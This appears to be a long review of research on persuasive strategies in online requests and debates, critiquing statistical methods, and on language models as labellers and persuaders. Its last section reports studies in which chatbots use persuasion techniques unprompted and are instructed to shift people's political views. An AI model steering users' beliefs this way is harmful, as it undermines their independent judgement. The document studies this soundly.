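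In all three collections, the outcome predictor gave more attention weight to content than to strategy, and Chen and Yang concluded that content matters more to a request's success. That is plausible, but the weights only show what a poor predictor relied on. This interpretation also assumes that z contains content and not strategy. Chen and Yang do not report testing this assumption, which one could do by training a classifier to predict the strategy from z alone. The classifier should fail if the separation worked.

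They also averaged the attention weights for each strategy and found higher values for reciprocity, commitment, scarcity and impact than for credibility, evidence, emotion and politeness. They took this as a sign that superficial cues matter more in online forums than strategies that need careful thought. This fits their classification only loosely, because it lists impact among the strategies that readers have to evaluate, and emotion and politeness among the cues.

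### The order of strategies

Once every sentence has a label, researchers can also ask whether the order of strategies matters. Shaikh, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Ordering of Rhetorical Strategies in Persuasive Requests*, studied this on r/Borrow. They trained an autoencoder of the same kind, without outcomes, to separate content from five strategies, and then trained a second network to predict which requests received a loan. In each request they looked for the sentence to which this network gave most weight and took it together with its two neighbours. The start and end of a request also counted as positions. The resulting triplets went with very different success rates, compared with 48.5% for all requests:

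| Triplet | Share that received the loan |
|---|---|
| Politeness, politeness, end | 82% |
| Reciprocity, politeness, end | 76% |
| Concreteness, politeness, end | 71% |
| Concreteness, impact, concreteness | 34% |
| Concreteness, concreteness, concreteness | 31% |
| Concreteness, concreteness, impact | 27% |

Requests that ended politely thus tended to succeed, while those with runs of concrete sentences tended to fail. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that a string of facts without any emotional appeal comes across as a demand. But their example, in which a traveller stranded in Colorado by a cancelled flight offers to prove it, doesn't read much like a demand. The researchers think people who bother to close politely have probably also put effort into the rest of the request, and they don't claim that the polite ending itself wins over lenders.

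Another possible explanation is that the success rates partly reflect how the network selects its triplets. The network had learned to predict success, so it may focus on the end of requests that look promising and on the middle of those that don't. The nine most successful triplets all include the end of the request, and none of the thirteen least successful do. The triplet of two concrete sentences followed by politeness, with more text after it, had a success rate of just 36%.

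Shaikh and colleagues next edited 974 weak requests that contained one of the three worst triplets. The network predicted an average success rate of 0.11 for the unedited requests. Deleting the bad triplet raised the prediction to 0.43, adding one of the three best endings left it at 0.11, and doing both raised it to 0.42. They concluded that a bad sequence can make a request fail, and that adding a good ending can't make up for it.

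No lender saw the edited requests, however, and the network that made these predictions is weak. Its macro F1 for outcomes was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for random guessing, 0.60 for a simple method based on word counts and 0.65 for BERT. It also placed 98% of its attention on the triplet, on average. Deleting the triplet removes nearly everything the low prediction was based on, so the prediction should move back towards the average of 0.485 whatever lenders think. Without those three sentences, the stranded traveller's request would no longer explain why he needs money. Testing whether deletion helps would require showing some lenders the original and others the edited version.

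### Language models as labellers

By 2025, researchers had mostly stopped training networks for this purpose. Instead, they gave a language model the text and a definition of each strategy, and asked which strategies applied. Doing this without labelled examples is called zero-shot classification. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used it to identify the three most prominent of Chen and Yang's eight strategies in each message. A model that works from definitions doesn't have to learn what concreteness means from Kiva's vocabulary, but researchers still have to check whether its labels match those of human readers.

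A detailed comparison appears in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 300 sentences for seven strategies, and its labels were compared with the majority vote of 9 to 11 people. They matched in 91.75% of all decisions, which sounds excellent. But most sentences don't use most strategies, and in 83.46% of the decisions both answers were "no". Both sides answered "yes" about 12% of the time, so they would have matched in 78.25% of decisions by chance alone. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

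κ = (0.9175 − 0.7825) / (1 − 0.7825) = 0.62

That is about as well as Chen and Yang's assistants agreed with one another, but GPT-4o's errors differed by strategy. It found 89% of the sentences that people had marked as emphasising what is unknown, but half of the sentences it gave this label were false positives. It missed 42% of the appeals to credible sources. As a result, GPT-4o's labels made emphasising unknowns look more common than citing credible sources (22% of sentences against 12%), while the human majority found the reverse (12% against 17%).

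Human raters disagree too, which limits how well any labeller can score. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two members of the research team labelled 100 items and reached a kappa of 0.66. GPT-5.1 reached 0.57 with one of them and 0.735 with the other, so it agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) had two experts label 53 chatbot replies. Their kappa was 0.85 with all decisions pooled but 0.60 averaged over strategies, presumably because they disagreed more about rare strategies. Poungpeth and colleagues used these replies to compare three models, each with two prompts and three temperature settings, and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fifty-three replies are few for that choice when the list has 40 strategies. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled replies from five chatbots, including its own.

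Some checks of a model's labels are easier to pass than others. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), one of the researchers checked 210 of ChatGPT-4o's labels and judged 88% correct. Nearly half of all the sentences in that study were greetings and other talk without any strategy, which are probably the easiest to label. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), Petrova, Sokol and State report that an expert who could see the model's answers while judging them marked 84 out of 100 correct. In most of the 16 errors, the model confused similar strategies, such as an appeal to emotion and an appeal to empathy.

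Petrova and colleagues also made a stricter comparison using Persuasion for Good, a collection of 1,017 conversations in which one paid participant tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. Other researchers had labelled 300 of these by hand, using a shorter list of strategies. To compare the two lists, Petrova's team reduced both to three classes: appeals, questions that serve persuasion, and everything else. Even with three classes, kappa was only 0.51. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) also reports low agreement between GPT's labels and the human ones in the same collection, and treats the human labels as the noisy ones. That may be right, but low agreement alone can't show which labels are wrong.

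Some strategies are hard to recognize from a single sentence. For *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) had native speakers mark 25 techniques in parliamentary debates and social media posts. The annotators struggled most with techniques such as the straw man, which slightly distorts an opponent's position. To notice it, a reader has to remember what the opponent said. A deadline in a loan request is much easier to spot, since the sentence usually contains all the evidence.

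### Scores instead of labels

*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) instead kept content roughly constant. It used pairs of replies to the same post on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The two replies shared much of their vocabulary, but the post's author had credited only one with changing their mind. Five language models analysed each reply for six strategies, such as distraction and attacks on someone's reputation, and then scored it from 1 to 10 for each strategy.

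A small network trained on these scores picked the successful reply in 61% to 65% of 807 test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the models for a single persuasiveness score, with the original post as context, gave 59% to 62%, so the strategy scores added only a little. Showing a model both replies at once didn't work. Four of the models strongly preferred the second reply, so they were right in 78% to 85% of pairs when the successful reply came second, but only 31% to 38% when it came first. On Persuasion for Good, the scores were worse at predicting how much people gave than assuming the average donation every time.

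Labruna and colleagues checked four of the models against human labels for 536 news articles. The two-step method reached an F1 of 0.72, against 0.66 for a single direct question. They converted scores into labels using a cut-off for each strategy, and some cut-offs make the model irrelevant. For manipulative wording, three models had a cut-off of 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so every article counted as manipulative. All three matched the human labels for 90.86% of the articles, which must be the share that annotators had marked as manipulative. For distraction, the same three models needed a score above 9, which they hardly ever gave the forum replies. The method probably answered "no" almost every time and was right because distraction is uncommon.

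Language models also disagree with one another, and how much they disagree varies greatly between studies. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.10 to 0.55 for Labruna and colleagues' scores, and from 0.38 to 0.54 for Petrova and colleagues' three models. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 reached 0.82, higher than the kappa between the two human raters. Such high agreement may mean that both models are right or that they share the same biases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that three models agreed less than people did, especially on subjective categories, and accepts a label only if all three models assign it.

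Counting a label only when every model agrees removes many false positives, but it can also remove most of the data. Petrova and colleagues' three models labelled 104, 35 and 36 conversations as containing attempts to make the other person feel guilty, and all three agreed on only 16. Yet the difference in donations between conversations with and without these attempts was nearly the same whichever model's labels were used, so the disagreements hardly affected the comparison.

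## Which strategies make an online request succeed?

A request for $50 will succeed more often than one for $5,000, however well either is written, so measuring the effect of the writing requires comparing requests for the same thing. *How to Ask for a Favor* (Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2014) uses requests from Random Acts of Pizza, a forum where everyone asks for a pizza and the giver gets nothing in return. The forum shows who has received a pizza but not which request earned it, so the study includes only people who had asked once. Of their 5,728 requests, 24.6% succeeded.

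Their method was logistic regression, which also underlies most of the later studies:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of success and each x is a feature of the request. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Each b is the change in the logarithm of the odds when its feature increases by one and the others stay the same. Adding b to the logarithm multiplies the odds by eᵇ, the odds ratio.

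| Feature of the request or its writer | b | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Writer has posted on the forum before | 1.34 | 3.82 |
| Includes a picture | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| Promises to return the favour or pay it forward | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| Each additional 100 words | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Expresses gratitude | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Talks about work or losing it | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Talks about family | 0.22 | 1.25 |
| Talks about money | 0.19 | 1.21 |
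| Talks about a craving, a party or friends | −0.34 | 0.71 |

Strongly positive or negative language made no clear difference. Of 19 signs of politeness, only gratitude was associated with success.

Small effects add up in this model. A 50-word request about a craving, from a writer of middling reputation, has about a 10% chance of getting a pizza. The constant a is −2.02, the length adds 0.15 and the craving subtracts 0.34, so the log odds are −2.21. (The forum's age and the writer's reputation also count, but here they roughly cancel.) A 150-word request about a lost job and an empty bank account, with a picture, thanks and a promise to pay it forward, has log odds of 0.28 and a 57% chance.

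Althoff and colleagues present this as an opportunity for writers, but they didn't test whether rewriting a request changes its outcome. In a sample of about 2,000 posts, they found 84 with images, and 86% of those images showed some kind of evidence, such as an empty fridge or a letter of dismissal. Such pictures may persuade people, but they also identify writers who are really in trouble, since someone generally has to have been dismissed to have a letter of dismissal to photograph. Givers may also recognise those writers from other details that the regression doesn't measure. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here need, affects both the strategy and the outcome. Promises to pay it forward are similarly ambiguous, because they were also a sign, though not a very reliable one, of a more generous person. Among successful requesters who had made the promise, 9.9% later gave somebody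 a pizza, compared with 5.9% of all successful requesters.

The model's accuracy was also modest. Given one successful and one unsuccessful request, it ranked the successful one higher 67% of the time, or 63% when it had only the text.

Pizza requests all ask for the same thing, but they tell different stories. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) compared texts with more similar content. They paired each successful Change My View reply with the unsuccessful reply in the same discussion that had the most similar vocabulary. After removing very common words, they measured similarity by dividing the number of words that both replies used by the number that at least one used. This produced 3,456 pairs for training and 807 for testing. Labruna and colleagues later used this collection.

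Choosing the longer reply in each pair identified the successful one about 60% of the time. The best small set of features, which compared each reply's words with those of the original post, reached 65.1%. Successful replies used fewer of the poster's content words, which suggests that they brought in something new. They also contained more links and calmer words. These differences remained when Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply to the length of the shorter one, so length doesn't fully explain them. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these factors caused replies to succeed.

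The links and the pictures do point in the same direction, towards evidence that readers can check.

### When success changes the text

Kickstarter, a site where people raise money for creative projects, seems to offer much stronger evidence that language matters. Mitra and Gilbert (2014), in *The Language that Gets People to Give*, analysed 45,810 finished projects, of which 51.53% had reached their funding goal. A model given 59 facts about each project, such as its goal, its category and whether it had a video, mispredicted the outcome in 17.03% of cases. Adding 20,391 common words and phrases from the pitches cut the error to 2.4%.

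The wording of project pages probably predicted success so well because the text changed during the campaigns, rather than because the original pitch almost decided the outcome before anyone pledged. Mitra and Gilbert collected the pages in August 2012, after the campaigns had ended, and creators can edit a page while money is coming in. One of the strongest signs of success was "has pledged", as in a message thanking everyone who had pledged so far. Another page announced that the project had reached half its goal. Only a project with backers has reason to include such sentences. Mitra and Gilbert knew that pages could change and left out the separate sections for updates and backers, but this doesn't remove edits to the main page. Some of the 59 facts, such as the number of comments, also accumulate during a campaign.

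The persuasive principles came in afterwards, as an interpretation of the phrases. "Also receive two" predicted success, which Mitra and Gilbert attribute to reciprocity, because the backer gets a gift. But "signed postcard" and "an honorable mention" also promise the backer something, and they predicted failure. Mitra and Gilbert suggest that some offers are too small to attract backers. That may be true, but a principle that can explain both results gives little guidance to someone writing a pitch. (The word "cats" predicted success as well, and they had no clear explanation for it.)

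Conversations have the same problem in a different form, because a persuader responds to what the other person says. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected the donation conversations that Petrova and colleagues later relabelled, and randomly chose which participant would persuade. They used the 300 conversations labelled by people to analyse how ten strategies related to whether the other person donated. This analysis included 252 people after they removed repeat participants.

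Explaining how the donation worked was the only strategy with a statistically significant coefficient (0.31). The coefficients for emotional appeals (0.03), logical appeals (0.06) and appeals to the charity's credibility (−0.11) were all compatible with no effect. Personal stories had the largest coefficient (0.36), but they were rare, so the estimate was too uncertain to be significant.

Wang and colleagues point out that people who already intend to give may ask how to do so. In their sample conversation, the potential donor asks whether the money comes out of the participants' reward, and the persuader explains that it does. The random draw decided who would persuade, but the persuaders chose their own strategies and could adapt them at every turn. The result could also be due to chance. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one significant result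 even if no strategy works. Wang and colleagues also tested dozens of combinations of strategy and personality and found, for example, that emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extroverts. They warn against reading much into such results until they are confirmed with more data.

Even a promise was no guarantee of a gift. Of the 236 people who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 then gave nothing.

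### How much depends on the reader

On Kiva's team boards, a writer usually posts one message for everybody, so individual readers can't influence which strategy the writer uses. In *Persuading Teammates to Give*, Yang and Kraut (2017) analyzed 88,596 messages from 1,610 lending teams. They examined whether a particular team member lent to a particular borrower after a message about the loan, rather than how many people each message persuaded. An average team had 364 members, of whom only 2.4 lent, so Yang and Kraut kept every case of lending and sampled two cases of not lending for each one.

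The table gives the odds ratios from the model that includes all the features. For features measured on a scale, each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount by which cases differ from the average.

| Feature | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Reader has lent more money in the past | 6.56 |
| Reader belongs to few other teams | 1.60 |
| Reader and writer have had contact before | 1.35 |
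| Writer has lent to this borrower | 1.05 |
| Message mentions that the writer has lent | 0.98 |
| Message gives reasons why the loan or borrower is worthy | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Message uses "we" and similar words | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Message uses words for negative emotions | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Message mentions that time is short | 0.97 |
| Loan has less time left | 0.94 |
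| Writer is team captain or posts often | 0.80 |

Yang and Kraut conclude that heuristic cues work better than arguments in lending requests. However, the three largest odds ratios are for characteristics of the reader and the reader's relationships, which a writer can't change through wording. Attempts to use the same principle in words, by saying "we" or mentioning a contribution, were associated with either no difference in lending or slightly less of it.

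Even the effect of team identity may partly reflect who reads the messages. Yang and Kraut measured a team's importance to a reader as one divided by the number of teams she had joined, but someone in twenty teams may not read any of their message boards. Kiva doesn't record who reads a message, so the odds ratio of 1.60 could reflect attention to the board as much as loyalty to the team. The comparison with arguments is also uneven, because Yang and Kraut knew exactly who had lent before but used a model to estimate how well a message justified the loan. Its estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.66 and 0.64, and errors in such estimates tend to make a real effect look smaller.

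### Six strategies on two sites

In 2019, Yang and colleagues applied their trained network to 40,552 Kiva messages that nobody had labelled by hand. For each of six strategies, they took the highest probability that the network gave to any sentence in a message, and used these six numbers to predict the logarithm of the number of lenders. They did the same for 5,671 pizza requests from Althoff's data, this time predicting whether the requester got a pizza.

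The Kiva coefficients come from a linear regression with standardised variables. A value of 0.087 means that when a strategy increases by one standard deviation, the predicted outcome rises by 0.087 standard deviations. The last column converts the odds ratios for pizza requests into success rates, starting from the average of 24.6%.

| Strategy | Kiva coefficient | Pizza odds ratio | Pizza success rate |
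|---|---|---|---|
| Social identity | +0.087 | 1.104 | 26.5% |
| Concreteness | +0.041 | 1.111 | 26.6% |
| Emotion | +0.030 | 1.145 | 27.2% |
| Impact | +0.024 | 1.084 | 26.1% |
| Commitment | −0.015 | 1.062 (not significant) | 25.7% |
| Scarcity | −0.076 | 1.118 | 26.7% |

For scarcity, the conversion goes as follows. A success rate of 24.6% means odds of 0.246 / 0.754 = 0.326. Multiplying by 1.118 gives 0.365, and 0.365 / 1.365 = 0.267. A request with one standard deviation more scarcity therefore has a predicted success rate of 26.7%, about two percentage points above average. (This assumes that Yang and colleagues standardised the pizza variables as well.)

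The Kiva effects are similar in size. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the number of lenders is probably about 1.1, judging by their network's errors. If so, a one-standard-deviation increase in social identity is associated with about 10% more lenders, and the same increase in scarcity with about 8% fewer.

All the coefficients on Kiva are statistically significant, but with 40,552 messages even a tiny one would be. Adjusted R-squared is a better guide to their importance. It is the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for, corrected for the number of variables. It was 0.152 with only the team's characteristics and the amount requested, and 0.170 when the six strategies were added. Yang and colleagues correctly report a relative improvement of 11.8%, but the strategies accounted for less than 2% of the variation between messages.

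Most of that gain comes from identity and scarcity. If the strategies don't overlap, each one's share of the variation is the square of its standardised coefficient. That share is 0.0076 for identity and 0.0058 for scarcity, together about three quarters of the total gain. Commitment contributes 0.0002. A writer who follows all the advice in this table should expect only a small improvement.

### Why urgency goes with failure on Kiva

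Scarcity is the only strategy with a sizeable negative effect on success. The network's attention weights did not reveal this. In messages of two or three sentences, scarcity, identity and impact tended to get higher weights than concreteness, commitment and emotion, and Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that the first three matter more to success.

An attention weight can't show whether a sentence helps or hurts a request, because it is always positive. The network's last layer determines the direction of the effect. If a sentence mentioning a deadline has a weight of 0.6 and the last layer multiplies scarcity by −0.5, the sentence lowers the prediction by 0.3. A higher weight would lower it further. Weights don't reliably show the size of an effect either. Concreteness had low weights but the second-largest positive coefficient, while impact had high weights but the smallest positive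 coefficient. Chen and Yang's later ranking of strategies by attention has the same weakness.

The negative coefficient may have little to do with how people react to urgent language. Yang and colleagues suggest that some loans expired before team members saw the message, or that readers thought a loan that still needed a lot of money with little time left had no chance of being funded. Yang and Kraut's results partly support this, since loans with less time left did worse whether or not the message mentioned it. With the same time left, messages that mentioned it still did slightly worse, but their regression assumes that an hour matters equally at every stage of a loan. If the last few hours matter much more, the coefficient for mentioning a deadline would include some of that effect.

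Kiva's funding limit may also make some messages look less persuasive than they are. A loan closes when it is fully funded, and each lender puts in at least $25, so a loan that needs another $75 has room for at most three more lenders. Yang and colleagues controlled for the amount the borrower had requested, but not for the amount still missing. If members tend to post "only $75 to go!" when a loan is nearly complete, the message may bring in all the remaining money and still count as unpersuasive because so few lenders could contribute.

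Pizza requests don't expire in this way, and scarcity is associated with success in them, but it probably isn't the same strategy. The network's typical words for scarcity included "days", "soon" and "now". Althoff and colleagues used "now", "soon" and "day" to recognise stories about money, because people on the forum are often broke until their next paycheck. The text that the network labels as scarcity on Reddit may therefore mostly express need, which Althoff and colleagues had already found to help.

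### What the network's labels do to the results

The pizza results are also surprising because all six odds ratios are above 1. Even the ratio for commitment is slightly above 1, though Chen and Yang found hardly any commitment on that forum. A likely reason is request length. Yang and colleagues score each strategy by its highest probability in any sentence, so a longer request has more chances to score high. If each sentence had a 10% chance of a high scarcity score by accident, a request with two sentences would have a 19% chance of at least one, and a request with ten would have a 65% chance. Longer requests would therefore appear to use more of every strategy. Althoff and colleagues had found that longer requests also succeed more often, and Yang and colleagues didn't control for length, so every strategy would appear to work.

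The Kiva analysis is also partly circular. Yang and colleagues trained the network partly on lender counts, then used its output for almost the same messages to explain the same counts. Part of the gain in R-squared may therefore come from training that shifted the strategy probabilities towards whatever predicted lending. Training the network on half of the messages and running the regression on the other half would address this. So would using the network trained only on sentence labels, though it was a little less accurate.

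Then there are the plain mistakes. The network's label was right for 56.9% of the test sentences. Random mistakes usually shrink an effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 messages really use scarcity and attract 2 lenders each, while the other 800 attract 3 each. The true difference is −1. A labeller finds 57% of the messages with scarcity and wrongly adds 10% of the others:

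| | Really scarcity (2 lenders each) | Really not (3 lenders each) | Average lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled scarcity | 114 | 80 | 2.41 |
| Not labelled scarcity | 86 | 720 | 2.89 |

The measured difference is −0.48, less than half the real difference. If the network's errors were of this kind, the regression coefficients in the 2019 study would understate how much strategies matter.

Labelling mistakes that depend on the content can instead create an effect where none exists. Suppose that concreteness makes no difference. Of 1,000 messages, 200 are about women's groups and attract 4 lenders each, and the other 800 attract 3 each. Half of each kind are concrete, so concrete and vague messages both average 3.2 lenders. If the labeller gets the 800 right but calls all 200 messages about women's groups concrete, the messages labelled concrete average 3.33 lenders and the rest average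 3, so concreteness appears to add 0.33 lenders. This error is plausible for a network that treated "women" as a sign of concreteness.

The two kinds of mistake can occur together, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. To correct the coefficients, researchers would need a sample of messages with both human labels and outcomes, and would have to check whether the errors depend on anything else that affects lending. Yang and colleagues had such a sample for Kiva, but they report no check of the labels for the pizza requests.

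### When researchers choose the appeal

Experiments avoid most of these problems. When researchers randomly choose which appeal each person receives, need, length and the remaining time are the same on average in every group, so a difference in giving must come from the appeal.

The positive result for social identity has some experimental support on Kiva. In *Recommending teams promotes prosocial lending in online microfinance*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned members to receive different versions of an email encouraging them to join a lending team. The emails increased the number who joined, and joining increased lending over the following week. People were also more likely to join a team from their own area than one recommended for its high standing. In an earlier comparison, *Does Team Competition Increase Pro-Social Lending?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015) found that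 team members made 1.2 more loans a month than other lenders, but this may be because generous people are keener to join. Random assignment in the email experiment rules out this explanation, at least for the first week. Yang and Kraut also cite a Kiva experiment in which messages that stressed team identity and competition raised lending.

The experiments support the correlational evidence that belonging to a group matters, but they don't show that a writer can produce the effect with a phrase, because joining a team is a bigger change than reading the word "we".

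The best-known experiment on emotional appeals tests the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named person than to a large group. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, paid participants five dollars for a survey and then asked them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about a girl named Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story seemed to reduce its effect.

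Later evidence for the identifiable victim effect is much weaker. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 comparisons in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* and found an average correlation of 0.05, which corresponds to 0.25% of the variation in giving. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman found signs that studies without an effect had often gone unpublished. They then repeated the experiments of Small and colleagues with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The donations were hypothetical, so real ones might still show an effect, but a large general effect now looks unlikely.

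This fits the observational results for emotion, which are small or absent in nearly every study. It is less informative about concreteness, because the statistics that seemed to undermine Rokia's story described millions of people, while the facts in a Kiva message describe one borrower, her business and the money she lacks. Every Kiva borrower is identifiable, so the site offers no comparison between one person and a large group.

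The type of emotion may also matter. Medical Xpress (2015) reported on research by Alexander Genevsky and Brian Knutson, who linked positive emotion to success in more than 13,000 Kiva requests. They also scanned the brains of 28 people while they looked at borrowers' photographs and decided whether to lend. Yang and Kraut had counted words for negative emotions, which might be why they found no link. But Genevsky and Knutson didn't assign photographs to borrowers at random, and borrowers who smile may differ in other ways from those who don't.

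Descriptions of impact have had mixed results. *Giving from Cues* cites several studies in which donors responded to information about effectiveness. One of them, Karlan and Wood's *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), tested a charity's letters in which scientific evidence that its programme worked replaced part of a personal story. The evidence made no difference on average, but people who had previously made large donations gave more and those who had made small ones gave less. This is roughly what Chaiken's theory predicts if larger donors think harder about where their money goes. An average close to zero, like the small coefficient for impact on Kiva, can therefore hide opposite reactions.

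Urgency had a negative coefficient on Kiva, but an experiment with deadlines found no sign that they put people off. In *Now or Never!* (2017), Damgaard and Gravert varied the deadlines in a charity's emails and text messages. Shorter deadlines didn't increase giving, and people mostly gave soon after the request or not at all. The Kiva result therefore probably mainly reflects the kinds of loans that carry deadlines, not the deadlines themselves. In advertising, Yang and Kraut cite reviews in which scarcity raised demand for products only slightly, and limited time worked less well than limited supply.

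In the broadest review of this research, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (2022), Saeri and colleagues combined the results of earlier reviews. They recommend that charities focus on individual beneficiaries, describe the impact of a donation, make donations visible to others and point out tax advantages. Two of these recommendations resemble strategies in the 2019 study. However, any bias in the original publications also affects a review of reviews, and the advice to focus on individual beneficiaries is based on the same literature that Maier and colleagues found to be biased.

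Some experimental evidence, though from a different setting, suggests that a relationship between writer and reader helps a request succeed. In *A Personal Touch*, Karlan, Morten and Zinman tested text messages that reminded borrowers to repay their loans. Neither the timing of a message nor whether it stressed gains or losses made a clear difference. Messages reliably improved repayment only when they included the loan officer's name and that officer had served the borrower before. This resembles Yang and Kraut's finding that Kiva members respond more to people they have had contact with, although repaying a debt isn't the same as helping a stranger.

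Other people's contributions can also influence a decision, and most studies of wording don't measure them. Dambanemuya, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Words*, showed 500 people a crowdfunding project with two possible histories of earlier contributions. In one, the amounts and the gaps between them varied a lot, and in the other they were more regular. People more often chose the varied history when asked which would make them contribute. The same was true in a second experiment, where 750 people chose between two similar projects with different descriptions. These choices were hypothetical. But if a well-written request attracts a few early gifts, and the pattern of those gifts attracts more, an observational study that runs a regression on the text will count all of these gifts as an effect of the wording.

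Asking donors what persuaded them wouldn't solve the problem. Most participants in the second experiment said the project descriptions had guided their choice, but Dambanemuya and colleagues had balanced the descriptions and their order so that neither could explain the result.

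## Which strategies do language models use, and which change minds?

People on Kiva and Reddit use persuasive strategies to get something from their readers. A chatbot can use the same strategies when it answers an ordinary question, without being told to persuade anyone. Poungpeth and colleagues call this spontaneous persuasion and tested five language models for it.

The researchers took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or telling an anecdote. Each chatbot went through every combination of question and style twice, once with instructions to persuade and once without, for a total of 6,000 conversations. When not told to persuade, the chatbots still used at least one of the 40 techniques on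 the researchers' list in 7,654 of their 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular comments by people under the same Reddit posts.

The chatbots' near-perfect score mostly reflects what the list counts as persuasion, which includes giving reasons, or "logical appeal". Logical appeals were most common in answers to questions from the forum for simple explanations, where they appeared in 82% of replies. An answer about why ice floats has to give reasons, but it contains nothing for the reader to agree to or act on. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a reply that uses a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

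Length probably matters too, as it did with the labels for the pizza requests. If every sentence had a 30% chance of containing a technique, 66% of three-sentence comments and 99.9% of 20-sentence replies would contain at least one. Chatbots tend to write long replies, so length alone could explain the gap between them and the people on Reddit.

A score of 99.96% also has no room to rise when a chatbot gets instructions to persuade. The mix of techniques does change, which makes it more informative. (Some of these percentages follow from differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report.)

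| Technique | Chatbots | Chatbots told to persuade | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing: presenting information so that one side of it stands out | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
| Reflective thinking: prompting people to examine their own reasons | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

Chatbots instructed to persuade nearly stopped inviting people to think for themselves. The Reddit comments appealed to negative emotions 10.3 percentage points more often than the chatbots did, and to personal experience 7.8 points more often. Only the Reddit comments contained threats.

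The chatbots' techniques varied little with the user's style but a lot with the topic. In replies about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1%, against 19.6% overall, and logical appeals in probably about 40% (if each topic contributed the same number of replies). Poungpeth and colleagues worry that so much encouragement and affirmation could confirm harmful beliefs or keep people from seeking professional help. The concern is reasonable, but the audit involved no real users, so it can't show how often this happens. Techniques also varied by chatbot. Compared with the average for all five, Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11.1 percentage points more often, and Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 points more often.

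Models whose task is to persuade also rely mainly on information. Cheng and You had seven models argue for claims from debate sites and similar collections. Both small and large models most often used evidence, credibility and impact, the three of Chen and Yang's eight strategies that readers need to evaluate on their merits. The subject may partly explain this, because a policy debate has no deadline and gives little reason to appeal to scarcity. The audience also consisted of language models, and their responses varied too much to stand in for people's. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, but Mistral-7B by 1.48.

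The pattern looks similar with human readers. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as human persuaders. It also made more arguments, agreed with people more often, and gave more practical details, such as which vegan brands to buy. The human persuaders were better at asking questions.

Poungpeth and colleagues link their results to the elaboration likelihood model. In their view, chatbots persuade mostly by the central route, through logic and evidence, and people mostly by the peripheral route, through cues. This assumes readers work through the chatbot's logic. But Petty and colleagues pointed out in 1981 that a long list of reasons can also act as a cue, so chatbots, which can produce very long lists, may persuade by the peripheral route too.

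### Eight instructions compared

Counting how often a technique appears can't show whether it changes minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what does, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

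Each model received one of eight instructions at random:

- Information: present a lot of facts and evidence.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative. (A language model has to invent the experiences.)
- Moral reframing: connect the position to the person's own moral values.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the person's views and listen before arguing.
- Norms: show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
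- Debate: combine rhetorical devices from debates in the UK Parliament.
- Mega: choose freely among all of the above.
- Basic: be as persuasive as you can.

The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Prompts based on research into moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, which gave the model no advice. Deep canvassing may have done poorly because listening first takes time, and the conversations lasted only nine minutes on average.

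Tailoring the message to the person added little. Giving some models facts such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion raised the effect by 0.43 points. A smaller study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that neither customised nor interactive messages had a clear advantage over a generic one. In the larger study, however, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 points more than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written.

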